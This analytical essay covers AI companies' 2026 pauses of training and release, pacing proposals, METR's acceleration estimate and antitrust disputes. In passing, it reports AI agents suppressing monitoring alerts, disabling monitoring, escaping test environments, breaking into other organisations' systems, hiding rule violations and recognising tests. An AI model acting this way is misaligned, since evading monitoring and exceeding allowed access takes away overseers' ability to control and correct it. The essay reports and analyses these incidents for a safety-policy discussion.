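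But early model snapshots change, and evaluators are already short of staff and computing power, so automated monitors would have to do most of the checking. These monitors can fail. According to Boone's account of the California complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

Testing a dangerous model is itself dangerous, as Hugging Face's experience showed. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, thinks that earlier tests, stronger isolation and monitoring all help, but that it is hard to contain something much smarter than the people containing it. Testers would therefore need to start with weak snapshots of the model and few permissions,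 and someone would need the authority to stop a training run over a serious problem. A company that let outsiders watch but kept training no matter what they found would learn about problems sooner but be no safer.

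## Delaying training or release to gain time

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each stopped some of their training after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning. Anthropic suspended its riskier reinforcement-learning exercises on unreleased models for several weeks to give itself time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its isolated test environments. In November, it postponed the whole training run for its next model.

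A company can delay several different things, and alignment researchers gain something different from each delay, although people tend to call them all "pauses".

| What the company delays | What alignment researchers gain | What can continue meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| General release of a finished model | More time to test the model before the public has it | Internal use and work on the next model |
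| A training run | Time to improve training methods and security before the model exists | Use of existing models and smaller experiments |
| Staff use of a finished model | Time to test it before it acts on the company's own systems | Work on the next model with older tools |
| Use of a new model to improve its successors | Time to find a fault before the model can pass it on | All other uses, including alignment research |

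Delays can also deprive researchers of evidence. Anthropic learned about the worst behaviour of early Mythos Preview versions by monitoring its staff's use of them, and a longer delay would have postponed that use.

### Holding back a finished model

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026. The model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios. Anthropic said its safety framework did not require the restriction, because its assessment had found that catastrophic risks remained low. Anthropic therefore had no rule for when to end the delay.

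The delay did little to slow Anthropic. Its staff kept using Mythos Preview, and the company launched Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 over the next two months. On 9 June, nine weeks after the limited release, it made Fable 5 generally available with safeguards that restricted some cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic's alignment researchers could study Mythos Preview throughout, but most outside researchers could not.

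In November Amodei disclosed a broader pause, in which Anthropic had stopped the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as saying the pause had delayed some launches. Better classifiers make a model harder to misuse but don't make it better aligned, so alignment researchers benefit from this pause only if they use the extra weeks for alignment research.

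A release pause alone is the kind of delay Eli Lifland warned about, because internal use continues. But Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, which addresses part of his worry. The company limited the model's use while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

### The calls for a slower pace

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause development, Axios reports. At the same time, it disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code.

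In July 2026, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a joint statement that eventually had 1,386 signatures. They warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The world currently lacks the technical means and institutions to slow all the leading companies together, so they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them, without asking for an immediate slowdown.

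The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Some signatories added personal comments. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, expected new models "every couple of weeks" to raise the stakes of misalignment significantly, and worried that safety work would not keep up. Ilya Sutskever, who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, thought a slowdown would work only if it was international, and that a badly designed one could make things worse.

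Amodei gave his own reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which had shown him what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He proposed embedded evaluators, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments, but not a halt to training.

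Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with his proposals the same day, according to AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Neither Hassabis's reply nor Legg's signature committed Google DeepMind to delaying anything.

OpenAI delayed some work, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra. Fortune reported on 26 September that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time, after its agents again escaped from a secure test environment. Altman has said the world may need to pace AI development so that society has time to "harden" against new capabilities.

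Launches continued at close to their usual rate that autumn. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, and both companies released another flagship in November. This doesn't prove the companies were insincere, because they had probably done most of the work on those models before September, and a change in training plans takes months to affect release dates.

### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

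Amodei's first reason has some independent support. A small METR team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

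That interval understates the uncertainty. The figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. To explain the drop, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out the restriction to well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the result may not apply to more complex work.

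METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. According to Lorica, METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

If the estimate is right, a 60-day gap between flagship models now brings as much progress as a 120-day gap used to. In the six months a team might need to understand a fault, models would advance as much as they used to in a year. AI can speed up the team's work too, especially coding and automated tests, but it helps less with deciding whether a strange result means anything.

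### Six weeks without pretraining

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation of why Anthropic delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security for those models than it had at the time, and its main goals were to protect the weights from theft and improve alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would wait longer if its progress by January was unsatisfactory.

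Anthropic postponed the start of the model's training, though several news reports described this as a delay to its release. Postponing training, unlike delaying release, gives alignment researchers a chance to change things that are difficult to change later, such as the documents the model learns from.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*), although Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect. The figure is so small probably mainly because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Researchers can keep improving their methods with existing models and apply the improvements once pretraining begins, so the next model may be more capable than it would have been in November.

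The delay could still be worthwhile for alignment. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to correct a fault in its training, the next model will be better even if it is just as capable and arrives almost as soon. The estimate of 2 to 3 days measures only how much later the danger arrives, not how well prepared Anthropic will be.

### Fourteen days, or sixty to ninety

Amodei also wants to limit the use of new models to build better ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposes legislation to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without any human intervention or understanding. Häggström (2026) quotes the main provision in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. For an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, no company could use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later models,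 and a government agency could make the period much longer.

As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research. Alignment researchers could use the model from the first day, so for two weeks they would have a better assistant than their colleagues working on capabilities. The wait is as long as METR's recent testing windows of ten business days, so outside testers could finish before the model was used to develop its successors, provided they got access immediately.

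Suppose a company finishes a new model every 60 days. If its capabilities researchers had to wait 14 days before using each new model, they would be using the previous one about 23% of the time. With a 60-day wait they would always be one model behind, and with a 90-day wait they would be two models behind half the time.

A simple calculation shows why the effect depends on how fast AI is improving. Assume that models improve continuously, and that the speed of research is proportional to the ability of the best model that researchers may use. Ability then grows exponentially, at a rate r. A waiting period of d days means that researchers always use models that are d days old, and the growth rate falls to the value of g that satisfies:

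g = r·e^(−gd)

If ability would otherwise double every 180 days, a 14-day wait lengthens the doubling time to 189 days. If it would otherwise double every 30 days, the same wait lengthens the doubling time to 39 days. The rule therefore has little effect while progress is slow and a much larger effect during a runaway acceleration, when people most want to slow progress down.

The AI Futures Project uses a more detailed model. Lifland reports its median estimates for two milestones:

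| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates for 14 days assume the wait stays in force while AI takes over its own development, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment. The estimates for 60 to 90 days assume the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company could immediately use a series of slightly better ones. All these figures are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland describes them as highly uncertain.

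The rule would also need a definition of when training ends. Companies keep adjusting their models until shortly before release, and sometimes afterwards. If the 14 days began after pretraining, much of the wait could pass before the model was useful for research. If they began after the last round of post-training, a company might use an earlier snapshot to improve the next model in the meantime.

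### What the extra time would be for

Amodei opposed a slowdown in 2023 because he didn't see what researchers would do with the time. Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if they had an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability.

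The 2026 incidents support his first point, since today's models hide rule violations, cooperate against instructions and recognise tests, and researchers can study all of this directly. But by the AI Futures estimates, one of Anthropic's two voluntary measures would gain a few days and the other about two weeks. Even the longer waiting period he wants in law would delay full automation of AI research by only about two months. Gaining the year or two he hopes for would take much stronger measures.

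Lifland and his colleagues doubt that even a year or two would be enough to work out, with high confidence, how to align AI far more intelligent than people, even if companies use AI to speed up the research. They think making the risk very small would take many years.

The AI Futures Project also disagrees with Amodei about what to restrict. It prefers limits on computing power. Amodei is open to limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research, but prefers to block the training or deployment of models whose safeguards have not kept up with their capabilities. According to CyberScoop, he thinks this gives companies an incentive to build safer technology.

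Amodei's approach rewards safety if a regulator can recognise it. A regulator could plausibly do this for misuse, because testers can attack a safeguard and count how often it fails. Alignment is much harder to judge, since a model may behave well only because it recognises the tests. A limit on computing power would be easier to check, because chips can be counted, but it would give a careful company no advantage over a careless one and would need frequent revision as researchers learned to do more with the same chips. Lifland accepts that disputed judgements about risk are unavoidable, and agrees that the government should be able to block both releases and internal use.

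### Whether one company can slow down alone

Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI employees who signed the July statement, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

Olle Häggström draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or avoid it, whatever competitors do. He belongs to a camp that wants Anthropic and OpenAI to "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", or SURA. Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin wrote critical replies to *Against SURA*, a 2026 essay by a writer named Alexander.

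Part of this dispute is about what would happen after a company stopped. The world would lose a relatively careful developer and gain little time if the company's rivals carried on, but it could gain years if the decision persuaded a government to act. Amodei considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, though he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe AI was impossible. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing to China.

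Nobody has tested a long unilateral stop, but the 2026 cases show that a company can delay for a few weeks. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and slowed Astra, and it was still almost level with Anthropic in November. So the claim that no company can slow down alone is too strong for delays this short. It becomes more plausible as a delay approaches the length of the company's lead.

### Antitrust law

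A joint slowdown would avoid that problem, but it might be illegal. American antitrust law generally lets a company decide for itself to sell less or launch later, but restricts agreements between competitors to do so. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies' leaders agreed, through their public statements on 12 September, to slow development, and that slower progress makes paid subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country.

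Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, reports that American competition specialists feared a collective slowdown could be an illegal agreement. Public agreement with a rival's essay looks like weak evidence of a binding deal, particularly when all four companies kept competing. But the risk of a lawsuit could still discourage companies from discussing exact dates or limits.

Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work. They may have been referring to different kinds of cooperation, because companies can share test methods with less legal risk than they can agree on when to release models.

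The companies' later request seems to have gone further. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", which implies that the companies wanted to protect themselves from new competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

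Their suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement among the leading companies could preserve their lead whether or not it made anyone safer. A law imposing the same waiting period on every company would make a private agreement unnecessary. The plaintiffs don't object to companies asking for regulation or for an antitrust exemption. In September, though, President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

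### Too little, or good for business

Many of Anthropic's critics think its pledges are far too small. Häggström had compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and had understood Amodei to be proposing a slowdown to 50 km/h. After the November essay, he thought the proposal was closer to 85. He calculated that if six more generations of Claude remained before Anthropic lost control, and if progress stopped during each 14-day wait, the waits would add up to a delay of 84 days.

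He intended that figure to be generous, and it probably is. The AI Futures estimates of two to four weeks are for different milestones, but they account for research that continues while a model is held back. Lifland nevertheless calls the 14-day pledge "non-negligible" and values it partly as practice. A company that has tried a short delay will know how to enforce a longer one, for instance by stopping a researcher from using the new model to debug a training program.

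Other critics distrust the company more generally. More than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November, the day its shares began trading, to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports both events and says Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the November essay. Parekh, citing Reuters, says the shares had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before.

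The rise suggests that investors did not expect the delay to cost much, perhaps because they thought six weeks was short or that customers would value the caution. It is weak evidence about why Anthropic made the decision. A safety measure can be sincere and also help sales, and Amodei's "race to the top" depends on that. He has also openly said he wants a slowdown that lets the leading companies keep their commercial advantage.

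However, measures that cost a company nothing are weak evidence of its priorities. Anthropic's release pause probably costs it more than the 14-day wait does, because customers can buy a competing model in the meantime. In January, Anthropic will have to judge its own progress on security and alignment. If it extended the training delay while OpenAI kept training, that would be much harder to explain as marketing.
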